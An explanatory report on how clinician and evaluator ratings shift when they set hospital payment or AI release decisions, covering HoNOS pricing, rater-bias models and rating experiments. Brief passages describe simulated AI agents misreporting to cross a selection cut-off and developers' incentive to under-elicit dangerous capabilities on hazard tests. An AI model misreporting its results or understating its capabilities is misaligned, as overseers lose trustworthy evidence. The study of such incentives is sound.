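# How outcome ratings behave when they decide payment or deployment

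## What is being rated, and what the rater stands to gain

An outcome score is a number or category that records a patient's state, a change in that state, or how a system performed when tested. Hospitals use these scores to track how ill patients are and how far they recover. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. The people who produce the scores often have a stake in them, as when nurses rate patients they treated or a company tests a model it built. This matters most when a funder pays according to the score, or when a company uses it to decide whether to release a model, because some scores are then worth more to the rater than others.

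### One patient, two ratings

Mental health services in England, Australia and New Zealand widely use the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales (HoNOS). The professional who treats the patient fills in HoNOS, which makes it a clinician-rated measure rather than a patient-reported one. The clinician scores 12 items, including aggression, self-harm, depressed mood, relationships and housing, each from 0 (no problem) to 4 (severe or very severe problem). Totals run from 0 to 48, and a higher total means the patient is in a worse state.

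Staff use all the information they have to score the patient's worst state in a reference period, usually two weeks, as Crawford, Zoha and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improving the quality of mental health services using patient outcome data*. They do not read the items out as a questionnaire. A glossary describes the levels, but the clinician still has to judge whether two weeks of low mood was mild (2) or moderate (3).

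A fall in an adult's HoNOS score from 11 at admission to 7 at discharge is ordinary. *Effectiveness of treatment for 6813 patients with mental health conditions in Cambridgeshire* (Dean, Arnaoutoglou and Underwood, 2020) compared scores at first assessment and at discharge from English services between 2012 and 2017. The mean fell from 11.07 to 7.11 for patients with non-psychotic conditions and from 11.12 to 6.48 for patients with psychosis. It hardly changed for patients with dementia and other organic conditions (8.25 to 7.63). England had planned to use HoNOS to fund services but had not done so, yet Dean and colleagues still cautioned that staff might score more optimistically at the end of treatment than at the beginning.

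### How the payment rule changes the profitable answer

Australia pays by severity. The Independent Health and Aged Care Pricing Authority (IHACPA) sorts patients in public hospitals into case-mix groups, which are classes of patients with similar expected cost, and sets a price for each. It has used HoNOS to price admitted mental health care in this way since July 2022. IHACPA's *Australian Mental Health Care Classification Version 1.1 Final Report* (2023) describes the steps:

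1. The clinician rates the 12 items.
2. IHACPA multiplies each item by a weight, which it derives from the statistical relation between that item and the cost of care.
3. It rescales the result so that the weighted score again runs from 0 to 48.
4. It compares the weighted score with a cut-off. For adults aged 18 to 64 in an acute phase of hospital care, the cut-off is 9 if they are voluntary patients and 20 if they are there involuntarily. Patients at or above the cut-off go into the "high complexity" group and the rest into the "moderate" group.

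IHACPA's *National Efficient Price Determination 2026–27* (2026) sets the current price of one unit of activity at A$7,418. An eight-day acute phase for a voluntary adult patient, for example, counts as 3.3222 units in the high group and 2.4808 in the moderate group, or about A$24,640 and A$18,400 before adjustments. A hospital therefore earns about A$6,240 more if the weighted score is 9 rather than 8, but raising the score from 9 to 15 adds nothing. For involuntary patients, the gap between the two groups is about A$12,230.

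Rehabilitation hospitals are also paid more for patients first rated in a worse state, but on their scale, the Functional Independence Measure (FIM), a worse state gets a lower score. Clinicians use the FIM to rate how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. It has 13 motor items, such as dressing and walking, and 5 cognitive ones, each scored from 1 (total assistance) to 7 (complete independence). After a knee, hip or shoulder replacement, the hospital receives about A$13,550 for a patient whose first weighted motor score is 61 or more, and about A$28,340 for one whose first score is 44 or less.

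A more severe rating does not always bring a higher payment, even within a single price list. A community team's contact with a patient aged 65 or over in the phase that IHACPA calls "functional gain" is worth about A$471 if the patient is in the moderate group and A$377 if in the high group. For hospital patients of the same age and phase, the two groups have the same price. Staff can respond to such differences only if they know about them, and few ward nurses are likely to have read the price weights.

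The funder could instead pay a bonus for improvement. The example patient improved by four points, a cut-off that earlier researchers suggested for clinically significant change. If the bonus starts at four points, the hospital only just earns it, and would lose it if either rating were one point less favourable. If the funder pays for every point of improvement, the hospital gains from a higher first score and a lower second score for every patient. The second rating matters as much as the first under this kind of bonus, whereas it has no effect on payment under a pure severity price.

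Other funders pay for recovery, which they define as reaching a score on the other side of a cut-off. They often use the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Patients report how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more out of 27 is a common cut-off for probable depression. A service that earns money for each patient who starts at 10 or above and finishes below it is paid for someone who goes from 11 to 9 but not for someone who goes from 24 to 12, although the second person has improved far more. Only patients who are near the cut-off, or whom treatment could bring near it, affect the service's income. Staff don't fill in the form, but they may still choose when to hand it over and how to explain it.

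In all of these cases the money goes to the hospital or service, and seldom to the person who gives the rating. A salaried nurse gains indirectly, through a safer budget for the ward or a manager who is pleased with the figures. So the pressure on an individual rating may be much weaker than you would expect from the size of the payments.

AI developers face a related choice, with fewer people between the rating and the reward. Many have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Once a developer judges that a model has reached a threshold, stronger safeguards are required. A rule that makes further training or release depend on such a result is an evaluation gate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*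 (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Under the OpenAI policy in that comparison, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level requires safeguards even during development.

Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so the developer gains if the hazard rating stays below the threshold. It also gains from high scores on the performance tests that customers compare. The same skill can affect both results. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is worth more to programmers but also more useful to attackers, so its developer would like the results to show its value to programmers more clearly than its usefulness to attackers.

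| Rule | Answer that pays | Where the pressure is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity sets the price | First score shows a sicker patient (usually high on HoNOS, low on the FIM) | Patients just short of the better-paid group |
| Bonus for improvement | First score shows a sicker patient, last score a healthier one | Every patient, if each point pays; those near the required change, if there is a minimum |
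| Payment for recovery | First score on the ill side of the line, last score on the healthy side | Patients near the line |
| Safeguards required above a capability threshold | Low hazard rating | Models near the threshold |
| Sales depend on test performance | High performance score | Models close to their rivals |

Such pressure can inflate, deflate or compress a set of scores. Rating inflation, or leniency, means that ratings are on average more favourable than the evidence supports, and deflation means that they are less favourable. Lower scores on HoNOS indicate better health, so a discharge score that is too low is inflated, and an admission score that overstates illness is deflated. Rating compression means that ratings differ less from one another than the things rated do. If a ward gives nearly everyone a 5 or a 6 at discharge, nobody can use the scores to find the patients who left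 in poor condition.

The third term, gaming, means raising the rewarded score without the improvement it is meant to measure. Crawford and colleagues had gaming in mind when they warned that paying services based on outcomes could make the data less useful for improving care. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four explanations of a better score

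Suppose a funder introduces a bonus for improvement, and the average change on HoNOS then rises from four points to six. Gaming could explain the rise, but so could innocent causes.

**Real improvement.** Patients may leave in a better state because staff changed the treatment. Crawford and colleagues describe a hospital unit for older adults whose results on the depression item were getting worse while those of a similar unit were not. The team found that it was giving every patient with dementia a benzodiazepine sleeping drug at night. It stopped doing so, and outcomes improved over the following year. One unit's figures can also change by chance, so the case is suggestive at best, but funders hope to pay for this kind of response.

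**Honest but fuller recording.** Clinicians short of time may leave an item at 0 or blank because they did not ask about it. Once the score matters they ask, and they find problems that were there all along. First scores rise, and so does the apparent improvement if treatment resolves those problems. Blanks can matter a good deal. In the first version of the Australian classification, a single missing item put the patient in an "unknown" group. A ward that simply began to complete its forms would have reported more high-complexity patients without admitting anyone sicker. (IHACPA now accepts up to two missing items.)

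**Selection.** A service can improve its average by choosing which patients, cases or test runs count. In Cambridgeshire, 26,034 patients entered the services, and 6,813 of them (26%) had a score at both the start and end of care. This share, called coverage, was low even with no money at stake. Dean and colleagues found that the scores came from a good spread of clinical teams, but the scored patients within each team may still have differed from the unscored ones. A service paid a bonus for good outcomes would have a reason to complete the second form only for patients who did well. It could also accept more patients with conditions that respond to treatment, and fewer with dementia.

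**Misreporting** occurs when a clinician records a score that he or she has reason to think wrong, or shades a doubtful one in the profitable direction. Shading is harder to identify than outright invention because HoNOS leaves so much to judgement. For example, if a patient stays in hospital for only a week, the two-week rating period at discharge still includes the day of admission. One clinician might score the last few quiet days and another the whole period, and each could defend the choice. If scoring only the last few days becomes common in a hospital after a bonus is introduced, the records alone will not show whether anyone meant to mislead.

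The same causes apply to tests of AI models. A score may rise because the model is better, because the testers put more effort into elicitation (getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts), because the developer counts only the most flattering runs, or because someone records a wrong figure. On a hazard test, the incentive is to get a low score instead. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation gets a low score that accurately records the test but is a poor guide to what the model can do. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included commitments on elicitation, which aim to prevent such underestimates.

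Scores can also shift because the scoring rules change, even when the patients and raters stay the same. When IHACPA recalculated its weights and cut-offs for the current version, it applied the old and new rules to the same three years of records. Among records with all items complete, 24% moved from the moderate group to the high group and 7% moved the other way. Comparisons of the share of "high complexity" patients before and after such a revision need to allow for this reclassification.

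### How much raters differ when nothing depends on it

Clinicians disagree about scores even without a financial reason. *A review of the psychometric properties of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales* (Pirkis, Burgess and colleagues, 2005) found that most studies reported fair to moderate, or even moderate to good, agreement between pairs of raters on the total score. Agreement was poor on particular items, including depressed mood, relationships and living conditions. An international group has since revised the scales. In *Assessing the Content Validity of the Revised Health of the Nation Outcome Scales*, 32 experts from Australia, England and New Zealand judged most of the revised items important but noted that some combine several phenomena and can be ambiguous. Training still matters, and agreement between raters still needs to be tested on the revised version.

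Williams (2020), *Clinicians' ratings of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales*, gives a less reassuring estimate from routine records in New Zealand. Clinicians normally rate only their own patients, so a clinician who scores harshly looks the same in the records as one with sicker patients. To separate the two, Williams used patients whom two or more clinicians had rated at different times, for example because the usual clinician was on leave. These overlaps linked 88 clinicians and 778 patients in one network. Williams then fitted a statistical model that estimated the severity of each patient's problems and each clinician's tendency to score high or low, while allowing for change over time and differences between items.

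The clinician's tendency accounted for 38% of the variance in mean HoNOS ratings at first assessment, and the severity of the patient's problems for 51%. Williams also calculated a median odds ratio, which compares the odds of a higher rating from two clinicians picked at random. It was 2.0 (95% credible interval 1.6 to 2.6). If the less sensitive clinician rated half of 100 problems as mild and half as moderate, the more sensitive one would typically rate 33 of them as mild and 67 as moderate. The median odds ratio between patients was only slightly higher, at 2.2. At the extremes, a patient rated "none" on every item by one clinician and a patient rated "mild" to "moderate" on every item by another could both have problems of average severity.

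The study is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and its sample had longer-term patients and more experienced raters than the service as a whole. Williams thinks the sample makes the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the model treats all 12 items as signs of one underlying severity. If a clinician tends to see patients whose problems do not fit that pattern, the model may count some real differences between patients as differences between clinicians. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the broad finding that the choice of rater makes a large difference.

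When a patient scores near a cut-off, differences between raters can change what the hospital is paid. Whether a voluntary patient in Australia scores 8 or 9 may depend on who was on duty, and the payment differs by A$6,240. Such differences run in both directions and partly cancel out over many clinicians, unless whole teams share a habit of scoring high or low. Williams found signs that they do, although the differences between teams were statistically significant only after he left out one clinician with very low scores. Payment also gives all clinicians a reason to shift scores in the same direction.

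Williams argued against using raw HoNOS ratings for payment and proposed adjusting them for each clinician's tendency to score high or low, partly so that "gaming" could not attract extra funds. The adjustment would correct for a single clinician or team that scores high. But it relies on comparing raters with one another, so if every clinician's ratings rose by the same amount after a new payment rule, the adjusted scores would also rise and make the population look sicker.

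## Theory: why a rater shades a score, and what that should look like in data

Economists have studied this problem in the workplace, where a manager's rating of a worker helps to set the worker's pay. The manager usually spends the firm's money, much as a nurse's score sets a price that a health funder pays. Economists model what each person wants and knows, then calculate how far a score should move, in which direction and for whom. They can also work out which patterns an honest rater would produce, and these overlap with the patterns dishonest raters produce more than you might expect.

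### A rater who cares about the person rated

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, modelled a supervisor who has to balance accuracy against a personal interest in the worker:

1. The supervisor observes how well the worker performed, with some error.
2. The supervisor reports a score, and the worker's pay rises by a fixed amount for each point.
3. The firm makes its own observation of the worker, also with some error. It then cuts the supervisor's pay by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between the two scores.
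4. The supervisor cares about his own pay and also, to some degree, about the worker's. If he dislikes the worker, that concern is negative.

Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, the first point of exaggeration costs almost nothing and each further point costs more. The supervisor stops where one more point would cost him as much as he values the worker's extra pay, which gives a simple result:

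bias = concern for the worker × pay per point ÷ penalty for inaccuracy

Doubling the pay per point doubles the bias, and doubling the penalty halves it. If pay does not depend on the score, there is no bias. The model also implies that the bias has no limit if nobody checks the score, which is too strong, since people often give sensible ratings that nobody checks. *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022) tests a version of the model in an online experiment and adds the rater's own wish to be accurate, which has the same effect as a penalty.

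Prendergast and Topel's original model produces favouritism but no inflation on average. It assumes that supervisors' feelings towards workers average zero, so generous and harsh scores cancel out. Average ratings rise only if raters wish people well on the whole, as Kusterer and Sliwka allowed. Their version probably fits hospitals better, because a nurse who wants to protect the ward's budget has the same reason to shade every patient's score, whether or not she likes the patient.

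Compression has a different cause. The supervisor knows that the firm will compare his score with its own observation, so he tries to guess what the firm saw. A worker who looked outstanding to him was probably a little lucky that day, and the firm's observation will not include the same luck. His safest score is therefore closer to the average than what he saw. In the extreme case where all workers are equally able, any difference he noticed is an error, and he gives everyone the same score. Prendergast and Topel note that this happens whenever a rater's score is checked against someone else's observation, even if the rater has no favourites. A funder that audits scores could therefore reduce inflation but also make the scores more alike.

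Kusterer and Sliwka show that, in this model, the bonus itself adds the same amount to every score. It does not compress the scores, because it does not change how strongly they follow performance.

### A rater who fears one error more than the other

Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, assumed a rater who wants to give the correct score but does not know what it is. The rater feels worse about a score that turns out too low than about one that turns out too high by the same amount. The rater may sympathise with the worker, not want to discourage them, or want to avoid an argument.

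The rater first forms a best estimate by combining the observation with what he or she knows about people in general. The noisier the observation, the closer the estimate stays to the general average. This is good statistical practice, and it brings the scores closer together even before incentives affect them.

Suppose that under-rating someone by a point is three times as bad as over-rating them by a point. Raising the score slightly increases the error if the person's true level is below the score and reduces it if the true level is above, but the reduction counts three times as much. The rater therefore gains by raising the score until there is only a one in four chance that the true level is above it. In general, if under-rating is λ times as bad as over-rating, the rater picks the score that has a probability of λ/(λ + 1) of being too high. When both errors are equally bad, this score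 is the rater's best estimate.

With normally distributed quality and noise, the result is:

rating = best estimate + *z* × *s*

*s* is the standard deviation of the rater's remaining uncertainty about the person, and a share λ/(λ + 1) of the standard normal distribution lies below *z*. The amount added is the same for everyone, but people who performed badly gain the most because the best estimates are already pulled toward the average. In an example from Golman and Bhatia, the average is 50 and under-rating is six times as bad as over-rating. A worker who appears to deserve 60 gets about 61.5, while one who appears to deserve 40 gets about 48.7.

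The following calculation is original to this report and applies Golman and Bhatia's formula to invented numbers, on a scale where higher scores are more favourable. True quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the rater sees it with noise that also has a standard deviation of 10. An honest rater's best estimates then have a standard deviation of 7.1. The last two columns show the results if the scale stops at 60 and the rater records every higher score as 60.

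| Cost of under-rating relative to over-rating | Average rating, no ceiling | Share rated above the true average of 50 | Share at the ceiling of 60 | Standard deviation with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.0 | 50% | 8% | 6.6 |
| Three times | 54.8 | 75% | 23% | 5.7 |
| Nine times | 59.1 | 90% | 45% | 4.4 |

16% of these people have a true quality of 60 or more. The honest rater puts only half that many at the ceiling, because a high observation is often partly luck. The rater who is nine times as worried about scoring too low puts nearly half of everyone there, so nobody can tell the good from the excellent. Shading moves the whole set of scores up, but it reduces their spread only when some of them hit the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the standard deviation would be 7.1 in all three rows.

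Golman and Bhatia also derived the cost ratio from a contract in which the rating affects the worker's pay. The ratio depends on the rater's concern for the worker multiplied by the strength of the link between rating and pay. If this product is zero, the two errors are equally bad for the rater and inflation disappears. A product of 0.5 gives a ratio of three and a product of 0.8 gives nine, so inflation rises quickly as the link becomes stronger.

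The two models differ on whether better information reduces inflation. In the illustration, halving the noise would cut the inflation at a ratio of three from 4.8 points to 3.0, because a rater who is surer of the facts has less reason to be cautious. In the Prendergast and Topel model, as Kusterer and Sliwka point out, better information makes the scores less compressed but does not change the average. A funder that writes clearer scoring rules can therefore expect less inflation if raters are mainly worried about unfair errors, but not if they mainly want to help. On HoNOS, the cautious rater would shade most on items such as depressed mood and relationships, where clinicians already agree poorly.

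In both models, the bias can go in either direction. Golman and Bhatia note that a rater who minds undeserved high scores more than undeserved low ones, such as a manager who has to answer for the resulting pay, will deflate scores. Similarly, a clinician whose hospital earns more for sicker patients has more to lose by understating an illness than by overstating it. For an AI developer, wrongly rating a model as dangerous can delay a release, while the harm from wrongly rating it as safe may fall on other people or never come to light. A tester who gives more weight to the delay will give a low hazard rating when the evidence is thin, and may sincerely believe that the evidence supports it.

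### What a cut-off adds

Both models assume that each extra point is worth something, whereas many payment rules pay only for crossing a line.

Suppose shading a score by one, two or three points causes a clinician discomfort of 1, 4 or 9, and the higher payment is worth 5 to him on the same scale. He will shade by two points but not by three. If the higher payment requires a score of at least 9, he raises honest scores of 7 and 8 to 9. He leaves a 6 alone because it is too far away, and a 12 alone because it already qualifies. The records then show too many 9s and hardly any 7s and 8s. A payment worth four times as much to him would only double the most he would shade, to four points, because his discomfort grows with the square of the distance.

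Near a cut-off, even a rater with a fairly strong dislike of inaccuracy may shade a score. The preprint *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculated the most profitable report for simulated AI agents that fell just short of being selected but could reach the cut-off by misreporting. When only selection mattered, misreporting to reach the cut-off was the most profitable choice in 100% of cases. A penalty based on the squared error of the report lowered this to 28%. Some misreporting remained profitable because the penalty for a small error is very small, while reaching the cut-off brings the full reward. The share fell to zero only under a more elaborate scheme that correctly offset the benefit of being selected. To copy that scheme, a funder would have to know what the higher payment is worth to each rater, which seems unlikely.

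### Effort moves to what the payer measures

Payment can change the work itself as well as the score the rater gives it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why the change in the work is not always an improvement. In their model, workers divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the employer pays for the tasks that are easy to measure, workers shift effort to them from the rest. The usual example is a worker on piece rates who produces more items of lower quality.

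The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The strong response is part of the reason, because it draws effort away from everything the employer does not measure.

If a rehabilitation ward earns a bonus for improvement on the FIM, therapists might spend more time on dressing and walking, which the FIM covers, and less on managing pain or preparing the family for the patient's return. The patients would walk better and every score would be correct, but whether they were better off overall would depend on what they lost, which the FIM does not measure. AI developers face a similar choice between training a model on the skills that a popular test covers and training it on those that the test leaves out.

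An auditor who looked for distortion by rating the same patients again on the same scale would agree with the ward's scores and find nothing wrong, because the loss would appear only in a measure of something the scale doesn't cover.

### How much weight a score deserves once people respond to it

A payer who expects manipulation can correct for it if all hospitals manipulate equally. If every hospital adds two points to its scores, the payer can subtract two points and lose no information. But hospitals differ in how readily they manipulate, so a high score may reflect either good results or more manipulation.

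Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examined what a payer should do about this. In their model, each agent has a true level and a gaming ability. The payer sees only a score, which is the agent's true level plus manipulation. The manipulation equals the agent's gaming ability times the weight the payer gives the score. The payer wants the payment to match the true level as closely as possible.

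In their worked example, agents' true levels and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. A naive payer studies data from before the score mattered, finds that the score matches the true level exactly, and gives it a weight of 1. Agents respond by manipulating the score. The payer collects new data, finds the score less informative, and lowers the weight, after which the agents manipulate less. The process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, which matches what the new data support, but the best weight is about 0.59.

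The reason is that a weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the data, so a small cut does almost no harm to that use, and it improves the data by reducing manipulation. But once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data justify a weight of about 0.74, and the payer has to resist raising it. A funder that regularly re-estimates its price weights from fresh records, without allowing for gaming, would routinely raise them.

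With the variation in true levels set to 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives an average squared error of 1.00 if the payer ignores the score, and also 1.00 if the payer gives it full weight, even after subtracting the average amount of manipulation. The error falls to 0.32 at a weight of 0.68, and to 0.29 at a weight of 0.59. In this example, most of the benefit comes from discounting the score at all, and the extra discipline of lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 adds little. Frankel and Kartik show that this discipline can matter far more when the agents with the lowest true levels are also the best at gaming. The argument assumes that gaming ability is worth nothing to the payer. A college might reasonably value a talent for preparing for tests, and if it values that talent enough, the advice can reverse.

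Most outcome scores combine several items, and a payer can trust some more than others. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, found that the most accurate combined score gives some items less weight than their statistical relation to quality would justify, and others more, so that the total remains correct on average. An item loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort it, or if it is especially informative, probably because people gain most from distorting items with large weights. Suppose wards differ widely in how freely they score depressed mood, but all score self-harm in line with their incident records. A funder following Ball would shift some weight from mood to self-harm, even if mood were the better guide to a patient's needs before any money depended on it.

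Prendergast and Topel reached a related conclusion about firms, which in their model give too little weight to supervisors' opinions and too much to measures that nobody can corrupt, such as seniority. Unlike the later papers, they add that supervisors may value the power to reward people they like enough to accept lower pay for it. If the firm can pay them less in exchange for that power, it may do best to tolerate some favouritism and rely more on their reports. It is hard to see how a public health funder could do this.

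Inflation is also harder to correct when the scale has few steps. Prendergast and Topel observe that a firm can allow for general generosity if scores are continuous, but not so easily if a supervisor can only report "good" or "bad". HoNOS items have five levels and many payment groups have two, so a funder can't recover the honest score by subtracting the inflation.

### Five predictions, and the honest processes that mimic them

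The patterns listed below are more specific than a high average score, which good work also produces. Even a rater who always scores higher than colleagues may have a good reason. In *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) concluded that supervisors differ in how generously they rate at least partly because they differ in how well they manage.

**If raters shade scores for gain, the direction of the bias should depend on what the score decides.** They should rate the same patient as sicker when severity sets the price and healthier when recovery earns a bonus. Raters who are paid for improvement should therefore exaggerate the change between admission and discharge. But honest scores improve too, because people tend to enter care when they are at their worst and many would improve somewhat without treatment. Clinicians may also look harder for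 problems when they plan treatment than when they are about to send someone home. The prediction is therefore a strong test of shading only when raters judge the same case at the same time and only the purpose of the score differs.

**Scores bunch at cut-offs.** Shading should produce too many scores just on the paid side of a line and too few just short of it. An excess on the paid side proves little by itself because it can have other causes. The honest rater in the illustration put 8% of people at the top of the scale, and a weighted total built from a few whole-number items can cluster at certain values because of the arithmetic. Clinicians may also keep treating patients until they pass a line that has a real clinical meaning, which is roughly what the funder wanted. A shortage of scores just short of the line is stronger evidence than the excess, and the best evidence is an excess that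 moves when the funder moves the line.

**Spread shrinks.** Ratings should differ less once money depends on them, chiefly because more of them reach the end of the scale or gather at a cut-off. This is the weakest of the five signs because spread can also shrink without shading. A rater with poor information will honestly give scores that are closer together, better care can bring most patients close to full recovery, and training can remove differences that came from the raters. Payment can also widen the spread if only some raters respond to it. Kusterer and Sliwka warn against using the variance of ratings to judge how well raters tell good performance from bad, because careless errors also raise the variance. A better test is how closely the scores follow another record of the same performance.

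**Missing scores are not random.** In the models above, the rater must always report a score. A real clinician can leave the form blank, so selective reporting should show up as lower coverage among patients who did badly. Honest gaps can look much the same, because very ill patients may be unable to be assessed and patients unhappy with their care may leave before anyone can rate them again. A change in which patients lack scores after payment begins points to gaming, as do gaps that follow the financial value of the score more closely than the patient's condition.

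**Independent measures do not move.** If scores improve because raters shade them, a measure from someone with nothing to gain should stay the same. This sign comes closest to the definition of gaming, but it can mislead in both directions. The independent measure may stay flat because it covers something different, or is too coarse or slow to pick up a real improvement. Fuller recording can also make patients look sicker at admission while their true state, and so the independent measure, stays the same. Or the independent measure may improve along with the scores because staff have shifted their effort to what both cover. Detecting that shift also requires a measure of something the payment rule leaves out.

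## Experiments that change what a rating is for

Researchers have tested whether raters bias scores for gain. They told some raters that a score would affect someone's pay and others that it would not, or they changed who paid the rater. Because the researchers set these conditions themselves, real improvement and selection are unlikely to explain the differences they found. The raters were mostly managers, students, online workers and pollution auditors. None of the studies set out to examine clinicians or people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, so the results apply to hospitals and AI developers only by analogy.

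### Workplace ratings for pay and for research

Companies use managers' ratings to decide pay rises and promotions and to give workers feedback. Researchers collect similar ratings in confidence, with no consequences for anyone. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, that varied the purpose of the rating. Earlier research had split roughly evenly on whether raters were more generous when pay or promotion was at stake.

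Ratings for decisions such as pay and promotion were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings for research or feedback (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). Random error in ratings makes a real difference look smaller, and Jawahar and Williams estimated the gap at 0.32 after correcting for this error. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.32 would move a worker from the middle of the group to above about 63% of it.

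Three of the studies supplied 92% of the sample, and one study of naval ratings supplied 34,504 people, so Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally. Weighting the studies by size would have given an uncorrected gap of 0.40, or 0.31 without the naval study. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

The gap was larger where ratings were more likely to have real consequences. After the correction, it was 0.41 in workplaces and other field settings but only 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.50 when the raters came from organisations and 0.22 when they were students. It was 0.40 when people rated their subordinates and 0.09 when they rated their superiors. These comparisons overlap, and some include only six or eight studies on one side. The results varied far more than chance would explain. Jawahar and Williams estimated that the true gap could range from −0.46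 to 1.11 depending on the setting, so in some settings raters may be harsher when ratings affect pay.

These studies show that purpose affects ratings, but they don't show which ratings are right. A manager might inflate a score to get someone a pay rise, or mark someone down in a feedback exercise to encourage them to improve. Jawahar and Williams plausibly expected confidential research ratings to be closer to what managers really think, but they would have needed a separate record of how well each person worked to check this.

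### A rating task with a known answer

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) had such a record in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, a later version of the paper that tested Prendergast and Topel's model. They hired 780 people on MTurk, Amazon's online labour market, to type the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages with short time limits. Other people acted as supervisors. Each supervisor saw how one worker had done on one randomly chosen page, or on four pages in some groups, and estimated the percentage that the worker had typed correctly across all ten pages. Supervisors also saw the distribution of all the workers' results, which averaged 42.5%.

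Kusterer and Sliwka randomly divided the pairs into six groups of 130. In four of the groups, the worker earned a bonus of two cents for each point of the rating. The researchers paid the bonus, so rating generously cost the supervisor nothing unless the supervisor's own pay depended on accuracy. In three groups, it did, and a supervisor lost 4 cents from a $4 payment for an error of 10 points and $1 for an error of 50 points.

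| Rating sets worker's bonus | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | True average (%) | Average rating (%) | Variation in true performance that ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 18.0% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 | 7.5% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 12.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 13.4% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 | 16.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 26.4% |

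The average rating was close to the truth without a bonus and 8.3 points higher with one, although the supervisors would never meet the workers and gained nothing from being generous. The increase was about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings, well above the average in the laboratory studies that Jawahar and Williams combined (0.07 before correction) and close to the average in field settings (0.32). Ratings in older laboratory studies usually had little or no real effect on anyone, which may explain why those studies found so little inflation.

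Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of the inflation. It had no clear effect on the average rating when the worker had no bonus, because there was hardly any inflation to remove. A health funder could not easily pay for accuracy this way, because it has no count of correct answers to compare with a clinician's score.

The experiment also tested whether better information reduces inflation, as Golman and Bhatia's model predicts and Prendergast and Topel's does not. Supervisors who saw four pages followed the observed performance more closely, but their average rating was only about one point lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. This favours Prendergast and Topel's model, although the experiment could have missed a modest reduction with groups of this size. As their model also predicts, the bonus did not compress the ratings, because supervisors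 added roughly the same amount on average for weak and strong workers.

But supervisors differed in how much they inflated ratings, so the ratings became a poorer guide to who had worked well. When supervisors were not paid for accuracy, ratings predicted 18% of the variation in true performance if no bonus was at stake and 7.5% if one was. The evidence that ratings became less informative is weaker than the evidence for inflation. In Kusterer and Sliwka's main tests of rating quality, the bonus's negative effect was significant only at the 10% level.

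Kusterer and Sliwka expected the bonus to have most effect on supervisors who cared most about other people's earnings, which they measured with a set of choices about sharing money. They found no sign of this. More generous supervisors gave higher ratings when neither the worker's bonus nor their own pay depended on the ratings, but across the whole experiment they also spent longer on the task and made smaller errors. Kusterer and Sliwka suggest that people who care about others take more trouble over rating them, but this explanation is tentative because they had not planned to study it. It is still a reason to doubt that a hospital could prevent inflated ratings by choosing less sympathetic raters.

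### An AI model as the rater

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, repeated part of this experiment with an AI model, GPT-5-mini, as the supervisor. They gave it the same information about the workers in two of the original groups, and in some cases told it that its rating would set the worker's bonus. This changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point, while the human supervisors' ratings rose by 9.7 points after allowing for the performance they had seen. The human ratings come from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, so they do not independently confirm its result.

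The model's average error was also about 9 points smaller than the human supervisors' error without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

In other tasks, however, the same model gave generous ratings without any mention of a bonus. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave about 60% of them the middle score, a pattern known as centrality, and almost never used the lowest. When they told it to give a 1 to the worst fifth of executives and a 2 to the next fifth, it gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives at a time, its scores varied more, but it still gave a 1 to only 0.8%.

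Nobody can say exactly how good a chief executive is, so Rilke and Sliwka also had the model write job applications at five levels of quality and had a separate copy rate them. On an ordinary scale, the ratings were again too generous. But when they told the copy to rate five applications at once and sort them into fifths, it put roughly the right share in each fifth.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to rate generously from human writing, which tends to avoid harsh judgements of people. If so, the scores may have been shaped by the rating habits of people who had something to gain, even though the model had no stake in the scores. Generous scores are therefore poor evidence that a rater was responding to an incentive.

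Rilke and Sliwka's results also do not show that replacing human raters with AI removes the effect of money. They mentioned a bonus only in the typing task, where the model had a number to work from. Rating a patient's mood or relationships on HoNOS takes more judgement, as does rating an executive. The bonus was also for the worker, whereas an AI developer that uses a model to score its own safety tests still has something to gain, and its staff still choose the instructions and the test runs.

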